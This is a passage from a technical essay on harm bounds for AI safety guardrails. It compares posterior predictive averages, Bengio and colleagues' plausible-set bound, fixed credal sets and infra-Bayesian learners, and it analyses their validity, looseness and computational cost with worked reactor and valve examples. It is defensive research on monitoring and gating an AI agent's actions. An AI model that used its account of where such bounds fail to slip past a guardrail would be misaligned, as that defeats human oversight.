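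The first and third problems come from how Peden and colleagues apply the rule. They set the lower limit for heads at 0.75 times the upper limit, and do the same separately for tails. A designer could instead discard priors in a single step, based on how well each predicted the whole record. After 200 heads, the probability of another head would then be at least 0.75^(1/200), or about 0.9986, under every remaining prior. The sure loss would also disappear, because the intervals for heads and tails would come from the same set of priors.

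The second problem remains serious for a guardrail. With a cut-off of 0.75, one safe run rules out any theory that gives a release a probability above about 0.25. A designer could choose a much lower cut-off, but would lose some of the faster learning that makes the rule attractive. A single cut on the whole record at least allows recovery, since a prior that fails today can pass after more data. Scientist AI's plausible set has the same advantage, as the return of the hidden crack showed.

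### When the risk can change

All of these methods learn by checking which theories predicted the past well. This helps only if the past is a guide to the future. Suppose a chemical process has completed 1,000 runs without a release, and two engineers interpret this record differently.

The first engineer believes that the probability of a release is the same in every run, and is either 0.001 or 0.02. The safe runs favour the lower rate by a factor of

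(0.999 / 0.98)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 200 million

With equal priors, the posterior probability of the higher rate is about 5 in a billion. Unless α is almost zero, the plausible set contains only the lower rate, and the harm bound is 0.001.

The second engineer believes that the probability of harm can change from run to run, taking any value from 0.001 to 0.02, and has no basis for predicting it. Perhaps each run uses raw material from a new supplier. This engineer's credal set includes a distribution in which the rate is 0.001 for the first 1,000 runs and 0.02 for the next run. That distribution gives the 1,000 safe runs a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as a constant rate of 0.001 does. No member of the set gives them a higher probability, so even the strictest Alpha Cut would keep this distribution. The upper probability of harm on the next run is therefore still 0.02, and would be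 the same after a million safe runs.

*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) makes the same distinction with urns of five black and white balls. A single coin toss decides the colour of one ball. The player knows only that the other four include at least one black and one white ball. If every draw comes from the same urn, the player can eventually learn its contents from the proportion of black balls drawn. If instead a new administrator replaces the four balls before each draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did, the player can still hope to learn the colour of the fifth ball, which never changes. But even if the player were certain that this ball is black, the next urn could contain two to four black balls, so the probability of drawing black could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

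Their model has a set of priors for the features that stay the same and a set of likelihoods for those that change. It uses a test much like Alpha Cut to discard poor explanations of past draws, but always keeps the full set of likelihoods for the next draw. With one prior and one likelihood, the model becomes ordinary Bayesian learning.

A posterior over fixed rates can't express the second engineer's belief. Adding a theory in which a new rate is drawn for each run, with all values from 0.001 to 0.02 equally likely, doesn't solve this. The theory makes the same predictions as a fixed rate of 0.0105, the average of those values. The 1,000 safe runs favor a rate of 0.001 over this theory by about 14,000 to 1, so the theory soon drops out of the plausible set.

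A richer Bayesian model would need theories about when the rate changes. For example, a designer could give a constant rate of 0.001 a prior of 1/2 and divide the other half among theories in which the rate jumps to 0.02 after run *n*. If the prior of each jump is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)), a jump straight after run 1,000 has a prior of about 1 in 2 million. After 1,000 safe runs, its posterior is about 1 in a million. α would have to be no higher than this posterior to raise the bound to 0.02, and would have to fall further to keep it there as the safe runs continued.

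Even this model allows only one change. If the rate can be high or low in every run, there are uncountably many infinite schedules, and no prior can give each of them a positive probability. The theorems of Bengio and colleagues assume a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one, so some schedules would always fall outside their guarantee. The Bayesian designer therefore has to decide which kinds of change to consider, while the second engineer only has to decide how high the rate could go.

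An infra-Bayesian mixture can represent both engineers' beliefs. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 1/2 to a fixed rate of 0.001 and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the rate can change freely between 0.001 and 0.02. In the worst case, the second hypothesis assigns the safe runs the same probability as the first, so updating each member by Bayes' rule leaves its weight at 1/2. The upper probability of harm is then 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0105, however long the safe record becomes.

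### Partial theories as common ground

The second engineer has a partial theory, which limits the rate without explaining what determines it. The two research programmes come closest on partial theories. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds from partial explanations would save computation and remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to a single correct model of everything. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid needing such a prior.

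Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, had already proved a result of this kind for prediction. Kosoy's "incomplete models" are partial theories, expressed as convex sets of probability distributions. For example, suppose a sensor with three possible readings returns one uniformly at random 30% of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring, and this fact alone is an incomplete model. Given any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true model on the list, with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the unexplained part of the sequence after seeing the forecasts.

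Kosoy's forecaster is a specially designed betting market. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a similar result for a single Bayesian predictor. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that mixes all computable theories, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Kusum's version adds a reflective oracle, which lets the theories refer to the predictor's own forecasts.

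The proof depends on this ability. Take any computable rule that gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of the next event. Now imagine a corrected forecaster that copies the predictor, except that it moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest one. The corrected forecaster is itself one of the theories in the mixture, so the predictor's total score can't be much worse. But whenever the predictor's forecast is outside the limits by a distance *d*, the corrected forecaster gains at least 2d² on average. These gains therefore have a finite total:

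2 × expected sum of d² ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

*K* is the number of bits needed to describe the limits, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the limits. The forecasts must therefore approach the permitted range, even if no theory in the mixture describes how the probability changes within it.

This is the clearest published link between a posterior and partial theories, but it doesn't provide a harm bound, because the predictor learns to stay inside the range and a guardrail needs the range's upper limit. A forecast of 0.001 satisfies the second engineer's limits, but the true probability in the next run could still be 0.02. Convergence can also be slow when the probabilities are small. If K + C were 100 bits, the theorem would allow the forecast to be wrong by more than 0.01 in nearly 350,000 runs. No computer can run the predictor exactly, because it needs the oracle.

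Scientist AI's guardrail can't directly use partial theories instead of complete ones either. Bayes' rule needs the probability each theory assigns to the data, and a partial theory gives only a range. The second engineer's theory gives the 1,000 safe runs a probability between about 2 in a billion and 0.37. Scoring each theory by the top of its range would favor vague theories. A theory that allows every possibility would get a perfect score, because one of the complete theories it allows assigns the records probability 1. It would therefore always stay in the plausible set, with a harm bound of 1.

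Taking the worst case makes sense for complete theories because at most one of them can be true, and we don't know which. Several partial theories can be true at once, and then the lowest of their bounds is valid. But the guardrail can't use the lowest bound among all the theories that fit the data, because false theories can fit too. For example, the theory that the probability of a release is never above 0.0001 is also consistent with 1,000 safe runs, even if it is false.

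Designers could write partial theories that exclude one another, such as "the rate is fixed" and "the rate changes between these limits". The guardrail could then give each theory a weight and take the highest upper probability among those that remain plausible. The designers would have to leave out the theory that allows everything, and someone would still have to justify the limits. For the process with 1,000 safe runs, the bound would stay at 0.02 until the engineers had some other reason to believe the rate doesn't change.

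## Which approach gives tighter bounds, and when do they hold?

The two engineers in the last example have the same record of 1,000 safe runs, but their harm bounds for the next run are 0.001 and 0.02. If the harm rate is fixed at 0.001, the higher bound is valid but twenty times the true risk. The lower bound is invalid if the rate has just changed to 0.02, because the true risk is then twenty times the bound. A tight bound is useful only if the assumptions behind it are true, so validity matters more than tightness.

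### What each method promises

The table assumes that the computer calculates everything exactly.

| Method | What must be true | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | The prior matches how often each theory is true in cases like this one | The right average risk across many such cases, but no bound in any single case |
| Plausible set | The true theory is on the list, with a prior above α/δ | With probability at least 1 − δ, a valid bound for every action at every time |
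| Fixed credal set | Some member gives the action at least its true probability of harm | A valid bound for that action, with no error rate |
| Learned infra-Bayesian hypothesis | The environment always stays within at least one hypothesis on the list | Average reward that approaches what the hypothesis guarantees, but no harm bound for a single action |

For a fixed credal set, the condition for the bound to hold is almost the same as what the bound guarantees, so the only hard part is justifying the set. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses the stricter condition that a credal set is valid only if it contains the true distribution.

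For the reactor, the bounds are 0.0038, 0.01 and 0.20, and each is best in a different case.

| True state of the vessel | True probability of harm | Posterior predictive (0.0038) | Plausible set (0.01) | Credal set (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.001 | 3.8 times too high | 10 times too high | 200 times too high |
| Worn seal | 0.01 | Too low | Exact | 20 times too high |
| Hidden crack | 0.20 | Too low | Too low | Exact |

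According to the posterior, the average is too low with probability 0.10 and the plausible-set bound with probability 0.01.

A designer can turn the average into a bound with a guarantee. The average is a sum over theories, so it is at least as large as the true theory's own term, which is its posterior times its probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never falls below δ times the prior. It follows that

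true probability of harm ≤ posterior predictive / (δ × prior of the true theory)

For the reactor with δ = 0.05, this is 0.0038 × 60, or about 0.23. A guardrail that averages would therefore need a threshold of 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, to give 95% assurance that the true risk is at most 0.05, and that threshold would block the higher pressure.

An infra-Bayesian regret bound allows a lot of harm. If a safe run earns 1 and a release earns 0, a regret of √T, ignoring other factors, is a shortfall of 100 over 10,000 runs. The learner could then cause 100 more releases than the best policy would in the worst case and still satisfy the bound.

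The learner's forecasts are not harm bounds either. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy's limit on the total error was about 10.6. If a release has a probability of 0.20 and the forecast is 0.001, the error in that round is about 0.09. The learner could make this mistake more than a hundred times without exceeding that limit.

These learners can also build sets that are too small for a guardrail. Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner that begins with a small set of possible average outcomes for each option and enlarges the set when observations fall outside it. Small sets make the options look better than they are, so the learner tries them. Kosoy explains that an agent benefits from an optimistic estimate when the estimate is right and learns something when it is wrong. This helps the agent find the best option, but a guardrail should detect that an action is dangerous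 before allowing it.

Kosoy and Pathak add that their learner may never discover outcomes that the adversary could choose but never does. This doesn't increase its regret, but it could invalidate a harm bound. If the probability of a release can be anything from 0.001 to 0.02 but has so far stayed at 0.001, a set learned this way may contain only values near 0.001.

### The price of confidence

A smaller δ makes the plausible-set bound more reliable, but it requires a smaller α, which lets more theories into the set. The table shows the effect for the reactor, where every theory has a prior of 1/3 and α is just under its limit.

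| δ | α must be below | Theories in the set | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1 | Sound vessel | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0167 | Sound vessel, worn seal | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | All three | 0.20 |

Raising the assurance from 95% to 99% makes the bound twenty times as high. The bound changes in jumps because it always equals the probability of harm under one of the theories.

Much higher confidence can require only a few times more data. The engineer thinks the rate of releases is fixed at either 0.001 or 0.02, with equal priors. For a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the higher rate drops out of the plausible set after about 190 runs without a release. For δ = 0.000001, it takes about 760. Making δ 50,000 times smaller takes only four times as much data because each safe run multiplies the odds against the higher rate by the same factor.

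This works only if the theories make different predictions about something observable at the plant. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, as in Bengio's 2025 research plan, and the true theory needs 100 bits. Its prior is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For δ = 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

A rival theory could copy the true theory but add an exception, such as "opening valve 7 causes a release". If nobody has ever opened valve 7, both theories fit the data equally well, however long the record is. The rival's posterior is smaller only because of the extra bits needed to describe the exception. If the true theory has most of the posterior, rivals with exceptions of up to about 100 bits stay in the plausible set. That is enough for about twelve characters of ordinary text, or much more in a language designed for describing plants. For almost any untried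 action, the set may therefore include a theory that predicts disaster, which would put the harm bound close to 1. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem. The posterior predictive hardly changes, because each exception has so little weight.

Some control engineers use a less demanding set. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) takes the worst case over a credible set, which is a set of models that together hold a chosen share of the posterior. For the reactor, a 95% credible set contains the sound-vessel and worn-seal theories and gives a bound of 0.01. A 99.5% set contains all three theories and gives a bound of 0.20.

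The designer doesn't need to know the prior of the true theory to build a credible set, but the guarantee is weaker. If the true theory is a random draw from the prior, a 95% set leaves it out in at most 5% of cases at any one time. This rate is an average over all the theories, so a true theory with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ could be left out every time until the data had made up for its low prior. The plausible set's guarantee covers every theory whose prior is above α/δ, and it holds at all times simultaneously.

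However, designers don't know which theory is true, so they can't confirm that α is small enough for it. If the list of theories is finite, they can base α on the smallest prior. An infinite list has no smallest prior, because infinitely many positive numbers that add up to 1 must include some arbitrarily close to 0. Overestimating the true theory's prior can leave designers with little or no assurance. With α = 0.016, the assurance is 95% if the true theory has a prior of 1/3, but only 20% if its prior is 0.02, and there is none if its prior is 0.016 or less.

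*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the plausible-set bound, argues that checking whether the set contains the true theory is as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The criticism is fair for a system that acts in the open world, but it also applies to credal sets, because someone has to check that their limits are wide enough.

The post also slightly overstates the problem when it claims that the guarantee has no fallback if the true theory is missing. Suppose a theory on the list always gives the next observation at least 99.9% of its true probability. After 1,000 observations, it gives the whole record at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its true probability. The proof still works for this theory if the designer multiplies α by 0.37, so the plausible set very probably keeps a theory that is nearly right about the data. After 10,000 observations, the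 factor is 0.000045, so this protection weakens as the record grows. The theory may also be badly wrong about an action that nobody has tried.

### Many actions

A guardrail usually has to check many actions, and small risks add up. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If a plausible-set guardrail allows *n* actions, each with a bound of at most *C*, then

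total probability of harm ≤ δ + nC

δ appears only once because it covers all the actions together. Other methods have to count it repeatedly. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for a short stretch of driving at a time. To cover a longer drive, one has to add up the failure probabilities of all the stretches, so the limit on the total grows in proportion to time.

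When *C* is small, most of the total comes from δ. With δ = 0.05 and *C* = 0.0001, the limit for 100 actions is 0.06. Reducing *C* to one in a million lowers it only to 0.0501. To keep the total risk to one in a million, δ has to be below one in a million, and for 100 actions *C* has to be below one in 100 million. The reactor could not run at higher pressure under such a rule, since even a sound vessel has a 0.001 probability of a release.

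When *C* is large, the sum soon exceeds 1 and is useless. A tighter bound for the second term is 1 − (1 − *C*)ⁿ. With a bound of *C* = 0.1 on each of *n* = 25 actions, this is 0.93, the figure from the exploding bandit.

The more exact formula requires each limit to hold given that nothing has gone wrong so far. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) warns that a common statistical method for calibrating AI agents does not automatically ensure this. The plausible-set guardrail meets this requirement while the true theory is in the set, because its bound accounts for the whole record up to that point.

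Designers can also start with a limit on the total and divide it among the actions. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allows the shares to differ as long as their sum stays within the limit. Suppose the reactor has a total limit of 0.05 for ten actions, where nine have a bound of 0.001 and one has a bound of 0.03. Equal shares of 0.005 would block the last action, although the ten bounds add up to only 0.039. Equal shares give the highest guaranteed probability of no harm under the more exact formula, but the difference is tiny. For a limit of 0.05 over ten actions, that probability is 0.951 with equal shares and 0.950 if one action gets the whole limit.

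LawZero's guardrail would need a similar budget. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest a fixed limit for each answer or a running budget, once developers have established how the individual increases in risk combine. Their limits apply to the log-odds of harm, so if the increases add up, the odds multiply. A guardrail that lets each answer double the odds could then let ten answers multiply them by 1,024, raising a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.09. To keep ten answers within one doubling, the guardrail would have to limit each increase in the odds to about 7%.

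With a credal set, the width of the interval also builds up. The table uses the second engineer's limits of 0.001 and 0.02.

| Number of runs | Lowest probability of a release | Highest probability of a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

An interval that seems narrow for one run gives almost no guidance about 100 runs. The plant might be fairly safe or very likely to have a release, and a guardrail based on the upper probability has to treat a release as very likely.

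Approximations can make the interval too narrow. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) gives an example in which a faster method of passing probabilities along a chain makes an event's lower probability too high. If the event is "no release", the resulting harm bound is too low.

### The closest experiment

No published test seems to compare a plausible-set guardrail with a credal-set guardrail on the same task. The closest is in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), which compares a credal set with a single estimate on a simulated driving task.

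A car has to reach its destination on a grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 0.1 probability of a crash, so the total risk is about 27%. A detour takes 26 steps and has no risk of a crash. The short route still has the higher average reward, 20.4 compared with 14. Each agent plans its route from records with 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but only 1 to 50 of every hazardous one.

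Löhr and colleagues tested three agents:

- One used the observed crash rates and chose the route with the highest average reward.
- One used the same rates but judged each route by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes.
- One also looked at the worst 10%, but used a credal set for the crash probability in each cell and assumed the worst case within it.

The credal set uses the same kind of test as Alpha Cut, with a cut-off of 0.15. The upper limit on the probability of a crash was 0.85 after one observation without a crash and 0.21 after eight.

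The agent with the credal set never crashed, while the agent that maximised average reward crashed in 27% of its drives. The third agent, which used observed rates and looked at the worst outcomes, was safe once the records were good enough. With few observations, it often drove into the hazard because it treated a cell without a recorded crash as perfectly safe.

This experiment is good evidence against treating an estimate as certain, but it gives no reason to prefer a set to a posterior, because a single estimate is not a posterior. Suppose a Bayesian agent began with a uniform prior for each cell's crash probability and also looked at the worst 10% of outcomes. After 20 observations without a crash, it would give each hazardous cell a crash probability of 1/22, and the probability of a crash in at least one of the three would be about 0.13. All of the worst 10% of outcomes on the short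 route would then be crashes, compared with about a quarter of them on the detour, so the Bayesian agent would take the detour too.

The example shows how loose a credal bound can be even with plenty of data. The ordinary cells on the detour carry no risk, but after 1,000 observations of each without a crash, the upper limit on each cell's risk is still 0.0019. Over the 25 cells between the start and the destination, this grows to 0.046. With only 100 observations per cell it would be 0.38, higher than the true risk of the short route. As Löhr and colleagues point out, the agent prefers the detour only if the records for the detour's cells are good enough.

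They also measured the trade-off between confidence and tightness, using photographs that many people had labelled. They treated the spread of answers for each photograph as the true distribution, then recorded how often a credal set contained it (the coverage) and how wide the set was. With a cut-off of 0, the set contains every distribution, so coverage is perfect but the set is useless. Their method achieved high coverage with fairly narrow sets. They leave open whether such sets can come with a formal guarantee.

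### Choosing between the bounds

The plausible set is the better choice when designers can list every possibility and the data can distinguish between them. If the process with 1,000 safe runs has a fixed release rate of either 0.001 or 0.02 per run, the records are long enough for a δ of one in a million. The bound on the probability of a release in the next 100 runs is about 0.10. The credal set gives a bound of 0.87 for the same period, and more data would never lower it.

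A fixed credal set is better when the risk is limited but can change in ways nobody can model. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car. Physics and common habits partly predict how other cars will move, but drivers have their own quirks, and the kinds of objects in view vary by day and place. A list of complete theories would have to cover all this variation. A limit based on how quickly a car can brake applies to every driver, so it can support a valid bound without such a list.

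The posterior predictive suits decisions with many small losses and a prior that has a good track record, because errors in single cases then tend to cancel out, though not if one error destroys the plant. Infra-Bayesian learners suit repeated choices in which the learner can recover from mistakes and other agents may respond to what it does. For a rare catastrophe in the open world, none of the four methods gives a bound that is both tight and well supported.

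A designer can also calculate both a plausible-set bound and a credal bound. If the assumptions behind both are true, the lower bound is valid and the guardrail can use it. If one set of assumptions might be false and nobody knows which, only the higher bound is safe.

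## What does each approach cost to compute?

With three theories, each of the reactor's harm bounds takes a few multiplications, but a model of a whole plant could have more theories than any computer could list. For a set of distributions, most of the computation goes into finding the worst member, while for a single posterior it goes into summing over all the theories. A neural network can learn to approximate that sum. A guardrail that takes the worst case over plausible theories requires both a posterior and a search.

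### Finding the worst member

Under a single distribution, the probability of harm is one sum. With a credal set, the computer has to find the distribution that makes the sum largest. If the set has flat sides, some corner always gives the maximum, so the computer could try every corner, but there may be too many. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) describes a set defined by *m* upper limits that has 2ᵐ corners, so twenty limits give more than a million.

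With intervals, there is no need to list the corners. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* uses a simpler rule in one of its proofs. For an upper probability, the rule starts every outcome at its lower limit, then gives the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. In the earlier example of a leak, the lower limits were 0.1 for an explosion, 0.2 for a fire and 0.4 for containment, leaving 0.3 to assign. Of this, 0.1 goes to the explosion, which brings it to its upper limit, and 0.2 goes to the fire. This gives the same worst distribution as before (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4).

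An interval Markov model needs one such calculation for each state and step, so it takes little more computation than an ordinary Markov model with the same states. The method relies on the worst case in each state being independent of the others. If the same unknown quantity affects many states, as in the plant with either small frequent leaks or large rare ones, maximizing separately in each state still gives a valid bound, but finding the tightest bound can be much harder.

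The number of states is also a problem, for single distributions as much as for sets. A plant with 20 parts that can each be working or broken has 2²⁰ states, again more than a million.

### When models have many parts

A Bayesian network avoids listing the states. It is a diagram in which each variable has arrows from the variables that directly affect it and a table of its probabilities given their values. A credal network is the same except that its tables can contain credal sets.

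Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *Credal Networks*, explain that the highest probability of an event occurs at some combination of corners, one from each local set. Each table that contains one interval doubles the number of combinations, so 30 such tables give 2³⁰, or about a billion, and each combination needs its own Bayesian network calculation.

A search that changes one probability at a time can miss the highest probability of harm. Suppose two valves should be in opposite positions, and harm follows if both are open or both are closed. Each is open with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, independently of the other. If both probabilities are 0.2, the probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Raising only one of them to 0.9 lowers the probability of harm to 0.26, so the search stops at 0.68. But raising both to 0.9 gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is the upper probability.

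A search that reports the probability of harm under one member of the set can underestimate the highest probability in the set but never overestimate it. A guardrail that relied on this search would have an invalid bound and could allow an action it should block.

The table compares how hard exact calculations are. "Polynomial" means that some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. A polynomial algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give one for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one.

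| Shape of the network | Bayesian network | Credal network, strong independence | Credal network, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, predicting the latest one | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree, where at most one variable directly affects each other one | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| At most one path between any two variables | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
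| Several paths between some variables | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

The results for credal networks come mainly from *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013). *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá) gives the comparison in the last row. PP-complete problems are roughly as hard as deciding whether most assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. An NP^PP problem adds a search in which checking each candidate can require solving a PP problem. Computing a credal bound has the same structure, since it involves a search over combinations and a Bayesian calculation for each.

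Inference in ordinary Bayesian networks can also be intractable, but using sets of probabilities makes some easy cases hard, including trees in which every variable has two values except for one that has three.

The last two columns use different definitions of independence. Under strong independence, the variables are independent under every corner distribution. Epistemic irrelevance only requires that learning one variable leaves the set of probabilities for the other unchanged, which allows more distributions and can make the bounds looser. In an example from Mauá and colleagues, two switches are each off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. If harm occurs when their positions differ, the upper probability of harm is 0.5 under strong independence and 6/11 (about 0.55) under epistemic irrelevance. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) presents the looser definition as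 a practical way around many NP-hard problems, but warns that the bounds may be too conservative to use.

Engineers can also design the model to keep the calculation manageable. If every variable has two values, such as "working" and "broken", and there is at most one path between any two variables, the calculation takes polynomial time even under strong independence. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) extends this to some networks with loops. The variables must still have two values, the parts with loops must contain only exact probabilities, and the parts must connect without forming further loops. The calculation is then essentially as hard as for a Bayesian network of the same shape. An engineer could therefore use intervals for a few poorly understood components and exact probabilities, where well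 supported, inside a control system whose variables form loops.

Approximation is another option, and its value for a guardrail depends on the direction of the error. *CREPO* (2021) describes a popular method called ApproxLP, which replaces the hard optimisation with a series of linear ones. Because it searches among members of the set, it can stop below the true maximum, as in the valve example. Methods based on belief functions, which assign probability to groups of outcomes as well as single ones, can err on the safe side. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* proves that, for a link between two variables, one version gives an interval at least as wide as the exact one if the intervals meet a certain condition. But in tests on chains, the intervals were often too wide to be practical.

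More encouragingly, Mauá and colleagues cite an approximation scheme for networks that are close enough to trees and whose variables take few values. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the inverse of the permitted error. A guardrail could add that error to the result to get a valid bound.

### Learning the sets from data

These calculations start from credal sets that someone has already written down. Kosoy and Pathak study how hard it is to learn such sets in a robust bandit, where the learner's reward is compared with the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

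In their main setting, an arm *x* is a point in a ball, such as a combination of temperature, pressure and flow. An outcome *y* is a point in another ball, such as a set of sensor readings. The reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome:

Cy + Bx + d = 0

For example, an equation might relate the average output to the temperature without constraining the level of impurities. In each round, an adversary can choose any distribution whose average satisfies the true equations.

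The learner doesn't know the equations, but it can collect averages that satisfy them. If *w* is the list of numbers (1, x, y) with *y* equal to the true average outcome, every possible *w* lies in one flat subspace. Without noise, each *w* in a new direction would reveal another dimension of that subspace. With noise, no single observation is conclusive, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid that it stretches as evidence comes in:

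1. The ellipsoid starts as a small ball, so small that it contains no possible outcome for any arm.
2. The learner picks an arm for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes inside.
3. It plays that arm for *n* rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

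Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so only about log *n* stretches can occur. If no stretch is needed, the average outcome was among those the learner allowed for, and its reward falls short of the guaranteed level by only about 1/√n per round. Over *T* rounds, total regret is about n log n + T/√n. Choosing *n* close to T^(2/3) keeps both terms near T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

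A better version replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty that increases with distance. It stops playing an arm once the average outcome has become too surprising, rather than after a fixed number of rounds, so a large surprise can end a block after a few rounds. This lowers the regret to about √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from the researchers' notes.

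The learner also needs an efficient way to choose each arm. It picks the arm whose worst outcome is best, so it has to maximise over a minimum. A standard technique called duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves one optimisation with six quadratic constraints. The mathematician Daniel Bienstock proved that a computer can solve such problems almost exactly in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed. The whole learner therefore runs in polynomial time, which limits how fast its running time grows but doesn't guarantee that it would be fast enough for a real plant.

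Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard:

| Change | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None: arms and outcomes both form balls | Polynomial, with regret of about √T |
| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| Arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat sides | NP-hard |
| Constraints become trilinear: they multiply arm, hypothesis and outcome together | NP-hard |

When each outcome is one of several separate events, such as "safe", "leak" and "release", the average outcome is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and a simplex is the natural shape. The hard case therefore includes a very common kind of model, although the proof needs many outcomes and many dimensions of choice.

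The hardness proof for polytopes uses a cube of arms with one dimension for each point in a network. Each corner of the cube divides the points into two groups, and the researchers choose the hypothesis so that the best corner has the most links between the groups. Finding that division is an NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT. A cube in 50 dimensions has only 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners. If the arms form a simplex instead, the problem is easy, because the learner only has to consider one arm for each corner, and a simplex has few corners.

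In these cases, planning (finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known) is already hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is hard. Under each hypothesis, every two points in a particular group of *k* points in a network are linked, and any other pair may or may not be. The learner picks *k* points, and its reward is the share of pairs among them that are linked. Planning is easy because a learner that knows the true group can pick it and get the full reward.

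But the adversary can show the same network in every round. The learner then has to find *k* points that are all linked to each other, which is another NP-hard problem, CLIQUE. With 50 points and groups of ten, there are about 10 billion possible groups. The learner sees the whole network in the first round, so it is limited by computing time rather than data.

These results are less discouraging for a guardrail than for an agent. In all the hard examples, a computer can quickly find the worst outcome for a given arm once the hypothesis is known. The difficulty is choosing the best arm or working out the hypothesis. A guardrail with fixed credal sets has to do neither, because it only checks the action the agent proposes.

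Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent does have to choose, and it limits computation by storing only the corner points of its belief. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* notes that the update is linear, so new data never add corners. Before each choice, the agent compares a finite list of policies under every stored corner. This works for small bandits, but the researchers leave large hypothesis classes and continuous states as open problems.

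### Training a network to return the posterior

Computing a single posterior with Bayes' rule requires adding up every theory's score, meaning its prior times the probability of the data under it. It doesn't require searching for a worst member. The sum was easy for the exploding bandit's 1,024 theories, but with 100 yes-or-no features instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰ theories. A computer that scored a billion theories a second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all.

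Monte Carlo methods avoid the full sum by moving between theories at random and spending more time on those with high scores. They can work well, but they generally need a new run whenever the data change, which may be too slow for a check before every action.

Amortized inference moves most of the work to an earlier stage. In one common form, the developers draw a theory from the prior, simulate data from it and train a neural network to predict the theory from the data. They repeat this many times. For any given data, the network's average penalty is

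−Σ P(theory | data) × log q(theory | data)

where *q* is the probability that the network returns. This is lowest when *q* equals the posterior, so a perfectly trained network would return the posterior without ever having seen one. Each new query then takes a single pass through the network. If training takes 1,000 hours and replaces calculations of an hour each, it pays for itself after about 1,000 queries.

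A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is useful when developers can score theories but can't list them all. The network builds a theory in steps, for example by adding one cause at a time to a diagram. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the network produces finished theories in proportion to their scores.

The name comes from comparing the method to water flowing through branching pipes. The amount reaching each theory should equal its score, and the amount entering each junction must equal the amount leaving it. In the reactor example, the priors are equal, so the scores for the sound vessel, worn seal and hidden crack can be 90, 9 and 1. Suppose the network's first junction separates "no fault" from "fault", and the second separates the two faults. Of the 100 units at the start, 90 must flow to "no fault" and 10 to "fault". Of those 10, 9 go to the seal and 1 to the crack.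 A sample therefore reaches the crack with probability 10/100 × 1/10 = 0.01, which is the crack's exact posterior probability.

After training, the network can draw theories with little computation, and a guardrail can average their predictions. But the network has learned the posterior only for particular data. To handle new data without retraining, it must take the data as an extra input and have been trained on enough different datasets. Bengio and colleagues think amortized inference is feasible for scientist AI because researchers have already used it for causal diagrams and for difficult posteriors in language models. Their bandit experiment doesn't test this because it uses an exact posterior.

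### How a good approximation can still be unsafe

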